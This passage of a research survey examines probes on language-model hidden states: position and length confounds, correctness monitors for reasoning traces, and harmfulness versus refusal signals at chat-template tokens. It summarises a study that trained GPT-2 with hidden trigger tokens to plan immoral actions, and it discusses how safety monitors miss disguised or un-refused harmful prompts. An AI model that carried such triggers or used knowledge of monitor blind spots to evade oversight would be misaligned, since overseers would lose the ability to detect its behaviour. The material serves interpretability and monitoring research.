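Position is a nuisance variable for most probes. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it contributes when a probe identifies which operation a passage of reasoning performs. The eight operations were extracting given facts, translating them into formulas, splitting up the problem, recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic and stating the final answer. GPT-5 marked and labelled the passages in correct solutions to mathematics and theorem questions. On a sample of 84 passages, its label matched the majority of three human annotators 76% of the time.

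The position-only classifier divides the trace into 50 equal intervals and sees only which of them a passage occupies. The text-only classifier sees the passage's words. The probe reads the average hidden state of the passage. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight operations. (Qwen2.5-7B has no separate thinking mode, so its traces are ordinary step-by-step answers.)

| Model | Position only | Text only | Hidden states |
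|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

A classifier given only position, without the text or hidden states, therefore ranks more than 70% of pairs correctly. It does particularly well on extracting facts and stating the final answer, which occur at the most regular positions in a trace. A probe for one of these operations would need to score well above 0.75 to be evidence of anything except position.

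The hidden-state probe beats position for every operation in all three models, but it could still be using position as well as other features. To check this, Jeong and colleagues took the trained Qwen3-8B probe and, without refitting it, compared only passages that start in the same fifth of the trace. AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973 in the five bins. A probe that relied mainly on position would have fallen towards 0.5, because passages in the same bin differ little in position.

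This is good evidence that the probe uses more than position, but the scores are rough. Each bin has at most 20 passages per operation, and four of the five bins had enough passages for only five operations. The scores aren't comparable with the overall 0.937, because telling five operations apart may be easier than telling eight apart. A position-only score inside each bin would show how well position still predicts the operation there.

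The hidden states' lead over text is harder to interpret because the text classifier receives only the passage, while the hidden states also reflect everything before it. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the previous 30 tokens, that token's score for the correct operation fell. A text classifier that also received those 30 tokens might close some of the gap.

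Another approach is to choose examples so that position can't predict the label. *ROM* (2026) describes a probe for overthinking, the stretch of a trace where further reasoning is redundant. It compares the last 20 tokens before that stretch with the first 20 tokens in it, across 61 traces from Qwen3-8B. Because the two windows are adjacent and the boundary falls at different points in different traces, a classifier that uses only position performs at chance, while the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.928. Wording explains some of the probe's performance, but a classifier based on single words and word pairs is only 63% accurate, compared with 86% for the probe.

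The choice of which hidden states a probe reads can also limit the role of position. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) pools only the most recent sentences, on the grounds that pooling over the whole trace so far would mix early and late steps and introduce a position bias. This removes one source of position information, but each hidden state in the window still contains information about its own position.

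### A signal that fades across latent positions

Sometimes a probe's score changes with position, and it is hard to tell whether the model's reasoning has changed or the probe has just got worse. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) presents a difficult case in a continuous-thought model, which reasons without writing text by feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Ramjee trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to reason this way about social dilemmas. In the experiments, the model has six latent positions between the prompt and the answer.

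The training also introduced two trigger tokens, T and O. T alone was paired with immoral reasoning but a moral final action. When O appeared as well, the final action was also immoral. The trained model chose the immoral action 87.6% of the time with both triggers. With T alone, O alone or neither, it acted morally more than 91% of the time. Ramjee calls the model "armed" after it receives T alone, because adding O would trigger the immoral action.

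For each latent position, Ramjee trained a probe to separate runs with both triggers from runs with O alone. The test was to separate armed runs from runs with no trigger. Both kinds of run nearly always end in a moral action, so a probe that only predicts the output would fail. The probes flagged the following numbers of armed runs out of 1,000:

| Latent position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
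| Armed runs flagged | 887 | 839 | 774 | 702 | 631 | 563 |
| Untriggered runs flagged | 94 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 83 |

The size of the decline is uncertain. These counts imply 74.0% accuracy at the sixth position, but the paper's main results give 58.3%, which is not far from chance.

Ramjee reads the decline as a real change over time, in which the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it. The hidden states offer some support for this, independent of the probes. Converted to angles, the paper's average cosine similarities put armed and untriggered states about 5.6° apart at the first position and 2.4° apart at the sixth, while the angle between armed states and those with both triggers grows from about 2.9° to 5.8°. So the armed states move towards the untriggered ones. But the overall angle can shrink while a small difference that affects the model remains.

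Alternatively, the later probes may be worse. Even on the contrast they were trained on, probe accuracy falls from 97.2% at the first position to 88.7% at the sixth. Suppression can't explain this drop, because according to Ramjee the runs with both triggers stay immoral throughout. The later probes are also trained on states close to an immoral answer, so they may rely more on features of the upcoming answer, which armed runs don't share.

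Ramjee designed the comparisons so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting O, but T is still a confound because it is present on one side and absent on the other in both training and testing. The probes may only detect that the prompt contained T. In that case, the decline would show the signal from that one token fading as the model moves further from the prompt.

Later latent positions can be readable in some models. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) probed CODI, another continuous-thought model, on a two-step arithmetic task and found the intermediate value highly decodable at all six latent positions. But those probes didn't have to transfer from one contrast to another, so the result doesn't rule out a transfer failure in Ramjee's model.

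Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

1. Train a new probe at the sixth position directly on armed and untriggered runs. If it does as well as a new probe at the first position, the difference is still there and the original probe failed to transfer. If it does much worse, the difference has faded, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.
2. Add a third trigger that has no effect on the reasoning, and train probes to detect it. If their accuracy falls at the same rate, the original decline may only reflect a fading token.
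3. Copy latent states from an armed run into a run that has O but not T. If copying the first three states makes the action immoral and copying the last three doesn't, the model's reasoning really does change along the way.

The copying experiment is the most informative of these because it measures how the states affect the model's behaviour, so its result doesn't depend on how well any probe transfers.

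## Trace length and probes for correct reasoning

A correctness probe uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether its answer is right. An operator could use the probe to decide which answers to check, or to stop a model that has already solved the problem. But harder problems tend to produce more wrong answers and longer traces, so a probe can predict errors fairly well from signs of difficulty or length, without detecting anything wrong in the reasoning.

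### Building a correctness probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for the intermediate answers that a model reaches before its final one. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a cue such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extract the answer that each chunk reaches, if any, and compare it with the correct answer.
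3. Merge each chunk that has no answer with the nearest chunk that has one.
4. Save the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each merged chunk.
5. Train a small neural network on these hidden states to predict whether the chunk's answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues did this for six reasoning models and four datasets, three of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. In most of the 24 combinations, the network they selected had no hidden layer, so it was a linear probe. AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, though that result is based on only 104 chunks from 25 problems. The test set had 30 problems, but they discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which probably removed some of the hardest. For a smaller model, a probe trained on the MATH benchmark scored 0.84 on MATH, 0.83 on easier mathematics problems and 0.63 on the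 logic puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe to save computation by stopping the smaller model at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.85 of being correct. The model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They also tested a rule that stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With similar token use, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy and the rule about 82.5%, so the probe must use more than a count of the answers so far. But the rule stops after the same number of answers on easy and hard problems, and one that stopped earlier on easy problems might do better. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well length, position or the question alone would predict their labels.

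### What predicts the label without hidden states

*U-Space* (2026) reports that, across four benchmarks, the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the two length distributions overlap heavily. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that output length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, and that the strongest length signal came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi also summarizes earlier work by Devic and colleagues, in which trace length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models.

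How strongly trace length relates to accuracy depends on the model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 93.3% among traces of moderate length and dropped to 44.4% in the longest tenth. Qwen3's accuracy was nearly flat across lengths, so researchers have to measure the length effect separately for each model.

Adjusting for trace length can also change the conclusions drawn from hidden states. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly a model's hidden states travel from the start of a trace to its end. In competitive programming, harder problems had less direct paths in every model. After adjustment for length, the correlation between difficulty and directness became positive in all six reasoning models (median +0.41) and was near zero in comparable models without reasoning training.

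An intermediate answer's position in the trace also predicts its correctness, but the direction can vary. Later answers within a trace are probably right more often, because the model has had time to correct itself. Across different traces, though, a very late answer usually comes from a long trace, which suggests a hard problem and so a lower chance of being right. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that gpt-oss-20b's median trace on MATH-500 had 252 tokens when the model made no intermediate guesses and over 1,000 when it made more than six.

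Difficulty may be the most important of these confounds. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score uses nothing from the trace, yet it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, as high as many published probes. It can't be used as a monitor, because it requires knowing whether the other attempts were correct, but it shows how high a probe could score by detecting difficulty alone.

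AUROC compares correct cases with incorrect ones, and the two cases in a pair may come from the same problem or from different problems. Bulut splits the overall score accordingly:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both traces answer the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives both traces in such a pair the same score, so its AUROC_within is exactly 0.5. If the dataset has one trace per problem, λ is zero, and the overall AUROC doesn't measure whether the probe can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

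λ is usually tiny even when there are several traces per problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested scores based on how certain a model is of its next token, not hidden-state probes. One of these scores had an AUROC of 0.583 within problems and 0.801 between problems. Pairs from different problems made up about 99% of the total, so the overall figure was 0.799, and the weak result within problems all but disappeared.

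### Survivorship and the first few tokens

A trace has a hidden state at token 500 only if it is at least that long. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right, using 300 tokens on each, and 30 of 100 hard problems right, using 1,000 tokens on each. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.81 at token 100. At token 500 only the hard problems remain, and its AUROC is 0.5. A plot of AUROC against position would seem to show that the hidden states lose information about correctness, although only the set of traces has changed.

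*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes this effect in real data. David had Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, solve 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, and trained linear probes on the hidden states of the last four tokens at several points in each trace. After only four reasoning tokens, AUROC was already 0.84. It fell later in the trace, but by token 512 only 566 of the 1,500 traces were left, most of them on hard problems. When easy and hard problems were analyzed separately, performance stayed nearly constant. David attributes the decline to the changing sample, which seems right.

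David also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that the model assesses its own chances of success within a few tokens. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only each problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but each group contains two of the benchmark's difficulty levels, and difficulty varies a lot within each level.

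The study's length baseline can't rule out that the probe relies on trace length. It uses the number of tokens so far, which is the same for every trace at a given point, rather than the trace's eventual length. David also capped every trace at 512 tokens. The success rates imply about 621 wrong answers, and 566 traces reached the limit. If most of these unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting which problems Qwen3-8B could finish in 512 tokens.

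Bulut rebuilt David's probe on public data with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, which allowed difficulty to be held constant. At token 4 the rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, and AUROC fell to 0.496. It stayed close to chance (0.5) at all ten points tested, up to token 512, so the probe could rank problems by how likely the model was to solve them but couldn't tell which attempts at a given problem would succeed.

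Bulut's results match David's only at the start. Bulut's overall AUROC had fallen to 0.586 by token 16, while David's stayed around 0.8 past token 100. The two studies used different models and different token limits, with Bulut's traces allowed to run to about 32,000 tokens. A label that partly means "finished within 512 tokens" may well remain predictable for longer. Bulut also collected the hidden states by running the saved traces through a compressed version of the model, which may have weakened some signals.

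A probe trained to separate attempts at the same problem did slightly better, reaching 0.556 at token 32 and 0.52 to 0.54 after that. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, the signal was concentrated in three problems that the model rarely got wrong, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. A monitor that had learned to associate long traces with errors would rate the successful attempts at these two problems as more likely to be wrong than the failed ones.

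Bulut predicts that the probe scores of Zhang and colleagues would also shrink substantially if measured within individual problems, but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues' probes have one advantage over David's because they read hidden states just after an intermediate answer, and one trace can contain both right and wrong answers. Problem difficulty alone therefore can't explain all the variation in their labels.

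### Three ways for a trace to fail

Subhnil and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on Qwen3 4B and 8B in thinking mode. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Their main probe is a small transformer that they trained to predict whether the final answer was correct. It reads hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at one token in each step of the trace. Each step is at least 400 tokens long.

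As described earlier, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 but beat a text classifier by less than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance. When they removed whatever a linear model could predict from trace length, rated difficulty, the problem's source and two features of the answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. Difficulty could still explain some of the remaining performance, because a dataset's rating only roughly matches how hard a problem is for Qwen3.

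A wrong final answer can also mean several things. The problem may be beyond the model, the model may have been unlucky, or one bad step may have ruined a good attempt. To tell these apart, Subhnil and colleagues cut each wrong trace at many points and had the model continue from each one several times. Let V(t) be the share of continuations from step t that reach the correct answer, with t = 0 for the bare problem. The best value still to come is

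V*(t) = max over t′ ≥ t of V(t′)

A trace counts as unrecoverable from the first step where V*(t) is 0.1 or less. The maximum prevents a temporary dip from counting as failure. If V is 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0 at steps 0 to 5, then V* is 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The trace therefore counts as unrecoverable from step 4 rather than step 2, even though no continuation from step 2 succeeded.

The table lists the three types of failure. The last column shows how often the probe missed each type, meaning it assigned a wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being correct.

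| Type of failure | Definition | Share of wrong traces (4B, 8B) | Missed by the probe (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Unrecoverable from step 0 | 56%, 53% | 72%, 80% |
| Failing step (called a PIT in the paper) | Becomes unrecoverable partway through | 39%, 38% | 71%, 81% |
| Near miss | Recoverable at every step tested | 5%, 9% | 49%, 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because only about a fifth or a sixth of all traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe seldom puts the chance of success below 50%. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The differences between types matter more. The probe was most likely to miss the traces that had gone irretrievably wrong. For the 8B model, after adjustment for length, difficulty, answer position and the initial chance of success, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss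 traces with a failing step than near misses. For the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

The first probe's ranking is not good evidence that Qwen3 is more confident in traces with a failing step than in near misses, because it reflects the probe's training at least as much as it reflects the model. A second probe, reading the same hidden states, ranked the two types the other way round. For the 8B model, the first probe scored a trace with a failing step above a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The second probe's training labels for wrong traces were the success rates of the continuations instead of the final result. The labels may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the probes also differed in whether they could use later steps when scoring an earlier one,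 in how training weighted the steps and in the training schedule.

### Finding the failing step

At the median, the failing step falls 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The length rule that Subhnil and colleagues compared with their probes uses only L, the number of steps in the trace:

predicted step = round( f × (L − 1) )

They chose the fraction f on separate problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a 21-step trace. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the failing step.

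The researchers trained one kind of probe, the pointer probe, to pick out the failing step directly from a completed trace. Another, the value probe, estimates the success rate at each step, and they computed the failing step from those estimates. The value probe has two scores because they tested it with two sets of inputs.

| Model and probe | Hits by the probe | Hits by the length rule | Runs in which the probe won |
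|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe, new problems | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, pointer probe, separate reference set | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, value probe | 36.4%, 34.0% | 48.1% | 0 of 10 |
| 8B, value probe | 42.9%, 40.5% | 50.3% | 0 of 10 |

No single probe beat the length rule in any run. The pointer probe came close enough that it may be as good as the length rule, but the value probe was clearly worse. The researchers did not test the pointer probe on the 8B model.

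The one exception was the pointer probe, which learned to classify the type of failure at the same time. The researchers trained five copies with extra weight on the rare types and five with equal weights. Averaging the first five gave 2.6 percentage points more hits than the length rule, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 5.0 points. Averaging the other five gave 1.7 points more, which could be chance. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of traces, and each was right about equally often. So the probe seems to pick up something besides length, but too little to be of much use so far.

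Position also explains most of the apparent drop in the main probe's estimate of success at the failing step. For the 8B model, the estimate was 3.5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere in the trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar relative position. For the 4B model, the gap shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Subhnil and colleagues point out two problems with their data. The labels are noisy because each comes from only 4 to 16 continuations per step. If the true chance of success from a step is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time. Of the 815 traces with a failing step in the reference set, the main collection classified 84 differently. Each continuation was also limited to 4,096 tokens, so a step may look hopeless because the remaining work doesn't fit. Bulut found a similar effect in two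 small models, where apparent breakthroughs in a trace were mostly the points where the rest of the solution first fit within the limit.

The second problem is a bug in the token positions. To process traces in batches, the researchers padded the shorter ones at the front but didn't shift the saved positions to match, so the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The researchers did not rerun the experiments with corrected positions. They think label noise hurt the search for the failing step more than the bug did. The size of the error supports this, since 512 tokens is only slightly more than the minimum length of one step, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing one. The bug could matter more for predicting the final answer, because the probe often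 didn't read the end of the trace.

### Late signals and early warning

Most of the information about correctness may be at the end of the trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) studied a model's output confidence, meaning how strongly it favours a few candidates for the next token, rather than its hidden states. They sampled 128 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 3,600 questions in mathematics and science. They then used a small network to predict whether each trace's final answer was right from the sequence of confidence values alone.

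The network's predictions from a 64-token window were generally better the closer the window was to the end of the trace. Survivorship could contribute, because only long traces have windows far from their end. But Liu and colleagues also compared the first and last parts of the same traces at equal lengths, and the last part usually gave better predictions. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, including more of the ending helped much less. Liu and colleagues report no length-only baseline and no comparison within questions, so question difficulty may account for part of the signal at either end of the trace.

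A monitor can't align its readings to the end of a trace that is still being written. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that hidden states predict relative position only roughly, so a monitor can't use them to pinpoint when the trace reaches its informative part. Stopping the trace that late would also save little computation. A late reading is better suited to deciding whether to trust an answer, send it to a person or try again.

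Some results are more encouraging for early warning. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that the pattern of a model's uncertainty predicts correctness relatively early in the trace on two simpler benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before the model wrote its next intermediate answer, whether that answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best, because about 77% of the training chunks had correct answers. But they weighted the training to offset this imbalance, and such weighting tends to lower accuracy, so AUROC is the fairer measure.

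Even a perfect detector of failing steps would save only a limited amount of computation. The median failing step comes 70 to 75% of the way through a trace, so stopping there would save about 25 to 30% of a typical trace that has one. More than half of the wrong traces in the study were capability gaps, which were unrecoverable before the reasoning began. An operator could save far more on these by estimating each problem's difficulty from the question and sending hard problems to a stronger model.

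## Chat-template tokens and thinking delimiters as places to read

A monitor that evaluates a request before the model starts reasoning has to read a hidden state from the prompt. It usually reads the one at the last prompt token, which is a template token in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. A template token is the same in every example and easy for software to find. If it comes at the end of the prompt, the model has also already processed everything the user wrote.

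Reading at a template token also removes one confound, the identity of the token being read. Every hidden state includes the token's starting vector, to which the layers add their updates. At a template token, this vector is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so it cancels when the difference-of-means method subtracts one average from the other. Any remaining difference comes from the earlier text. At the last instruction token, the starting vector varies between prompts. If most harmful prompts in a dataset end with a full stop and most harmless ones with a question mark, a probe can separate them by punctuation. The punctuation can still influence a template token's hidden state through attention, but not its starting vector.

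The model uses the hidden state at each token to choose the next one. In a chat model without a reasoning trace, the reply starts right after the prompt, perhaps with "Sorry" or "Sure". The hidden state at the last prompt token therefore has to carry information about the model's next action, so a probe trained there to detect harmful requests may detect upcoming refusals instead.

### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

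In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, none of which wrote a reasoning trace. They had noticed that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. A model has already processed the whole request at the last instruction token, so they asked what changes between that token and the last prompt token.

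Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so separating harmfulness from refusal requires looking at the exceptions, which are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. For each token position, Zhao and colleagues took two reference clusters of hidden states, one from refused harmful requests and one from accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the hidden states of the exceptions.

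| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The hidden states group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's response at the last prompt token. The researchers' forum post about the paper also covers the other template tokens after the instruction and the tokens just before them. The last instruction token was the only position where harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused both grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

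An ordinary test set would barely distinguish a probe that detects harmfulness from one that detects only coming refusals. Suppose the set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and the model refuses 950 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. A probe that perfectly detects only coming refusals has an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.02)/2 = 0.965 for harmfulness. Yet it misses all 50 harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones the monitor is meant to catch.

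The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the clusters. The last prompt token might still encode harmfulness, and the models might have misclassified the exceptions. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last prompt token, and added each to the models' hidden states. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. They then asked the models whether the request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". The table gives the typical results, including examples from the slides by Zhao and colleagues.

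| Request | Answer without the edit | Edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Add the refusal direction | "No" |

The last row is the most informative, because if the refusal direction encoded harmfulness, adding it to a harmful request should have left "Certainly" in place. The second row is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal, so adding the refusal direction would make it more likely either way.

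Replying to a comment on the forum post, the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test counts answers of "No", not refusals to answer. They accept that the direction may work superficially, by eliciting words of refusal. This fits Kazei's result that steering Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction reliably produced the opening phrase of a refusal but seldom an actual refusal. A probe at the last prompt token may therefore predict how the reply will begin better than whether the model will help.

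In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence than the steering tests because the directions come from different tokens. A model could carry the same information in different directions at two positions, and the cosine would still be low.

These results favour the last instruction token for monitoring harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning that reversed the models' refusals left the harmfulness signal mostly unchanged. The drawback is that the token at this position varies between prompts, so a researcher who reads it should check that the final word or punctuation mark doesn't predict the label.

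The template tokens also seem to influence whether a model refuses. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, again without reasoning traces. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length, so the template tokens after the instruction were at the same positions in both prompts. On the harmful instructions, attention from the final position tended to shift from the instruction towards those template tokens. When the researchers copied internal states from a harmless run into a harmful one, the model was more likely to begin complying if they copied the states at the template tokens than if they copied those at the instruction tokens.

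The split between harmfulness and refusal may depend on how developers train a model. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for the two, and describes a fine-tuning method that couples them across prompt and response positions. In a model trained this way, a probe for harmfulness might well detect refusal too, or the reverse, at either position.

### The same question in reasoning models

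In a reasoning model, the last prompt token comes before the reasoning trace, so the next token is a delimiter or the trace's first word. The token just before the answer, usually the closing delimiter or a line break after it, better matches the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the same split in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the input and a refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict. The average cosine similarity between the two had an absolute value of at most 0.10 at every layer. As in Llama 2, the directions come from different positions, so the low similarity is weak evidence of a split by itself.

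Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass affected refusal words at first, but the effect faded within a few layers and had vanished by the output. Adding it at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50 to 78%) and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size caused refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. So the harm signal does influence refusal in this model, but mostly by acting repeatedly as the model writes. If that holds more widely, a probe at the last prompt token of a reasoning model reads the model's state before the decision about whether to refuse has developed.

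Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked both signals through the reasoning traces of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The probes read only the updates that these modules add to the hidden state. They could detect harmfulness at all six positions tested. AUROC fell when the model began to reason and recovered just before the answer, perhaps because hidden states in the middle of a trace contain so much information about the task.

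To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues converted the hidden state h into a score z for each possible next token and compared two lists of tokens, R for refusal and C for compliance:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c), with r in R and c in C

They then measured how much more each module's update raised this quantity for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and added up the differences over all layers. For the MLPs, the total stayed small at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.94 at the same point.

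The jump shows where the model is about to write a refusal, but not when the outcome becomes predictable. In the middle of a trace, the next word continues the reasoning, so words like "Sorry" score low even if the model eventually refuses. A probe trained on the final outcome could find a signal much earlier.

A probe's result depends on the layer as well as the token. Across 18 pairs of base and chat-trained models, attention made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate mainly in the early layers. In the chat-trained models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the positive refusal evidence from MLPs, and the figure for thinking models was similar. A probe at a template token is therefore more likely to pick up refusal if it reads a late layer. Choosing a layer by its score on ordinary examples, where harmfulness and refusal agree, does not prevent researchers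 from picking one that mostly carries refusal.

An operator can also insert a template token and probe there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the assistant header partway through an answer. Hidden states at the header separated harmful from harmless text better than those at the last generated token, in models including Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. Part of the advantage may come from always reading the same token. But the header is also where the model would start a new reply, so the probe may again be detecting a coming refusal, in this case a refusal to continue the answer. A live monitor would have to insert the header into a copy of the text to avoid disturbing the answer.

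### When training changes the role of the template

Further training can change what a model represents at the template tokens, even if the template stays the same. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models, none with a reasoning trace, to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions. They ran the training once with the chat template and once without it, and tested every model with the template. In each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction between harmless and harmful prompts.

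| Model | Cosine with the original direction, trained without the template | Cosine with the original direction, trained with the template |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 |

In Gemma, training with the template reduced the distance between the two averages from 369 to 176. If the cosine of 0.53 was measured at the same layer as the distance, the gap for a probe that kept its original weights would shrink to 0.53 × 176 ≈ 93, about a quarter of its original size. A fixed alarm threshold would then miss many harmful prompts. AUROC might fall less, since it also depends on how widely the scores vary within each class. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the direction probably also reflects some differences in topic and style.

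Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the template at test time, such as the turn markers or the role names. This generally weakened the original models' refusals, but the amount varied by model family. No single token explained the effect of the training. A result about one template token in Llama is therefore a poor guide to which token to read in Qwen.

Safe behaviour in reasoning models also depends on the template. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DeShortcut-Align* that removing template text lowered safety scores on several benchmarks, even though the request stayed the same. During reinforcement learning, the gap between scores with and without the template grew over roughly the first 40 steps and then narrowed, while the model became increasingly likely to refuse harmless requests. They suggest that training first tied refusals to the template and later to sensitive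 keywords. These findings concern behaviour and don't show what the hidden states contained. But if the template's role changes this much within one training run, a probe at a template token needs retesting after every model update.

### Unusually large values

Some special tokens have hidden states very different from those of other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few entries of the hidden state can be thousands of times larger than a typical entry. These large values occur mainly at the first token of the sequence and, in some models, at early delimiters such as the first full stop or line break. They hardly vary with the input. Replacing them with zero ruined the models' predictions, but replacing them with their average made almost no difference, so they work much like constants.

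A constant can't separate two classes, so it does little harm to a difference-of-means probe that always reads the same token. It does distort cosine similarity. Take two hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each with one entry of 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. Even if the other 4,095 entries are completely unrelated, the cosine is about

1,000² / (1,000² + 4,095) ≈ 0.996

so the two states look nearly identical. The constant also becomes a confound when a probe reads different tokens in different examples, because it can then separate classes by how often each one contains a token with a large value.

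Hidden states also vary in size between layers. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found unusually large hidden states at the last layer. The harm and refusal directions were close to perpendicular in earlier layers but weakly aligned at the last one, so the alignment may come from a few large entries. Researchers can find such outliers by plotting the norm of the hidden state at each token and layer before comparing directions or choosing a probe site.

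### Replaying a saved transcript

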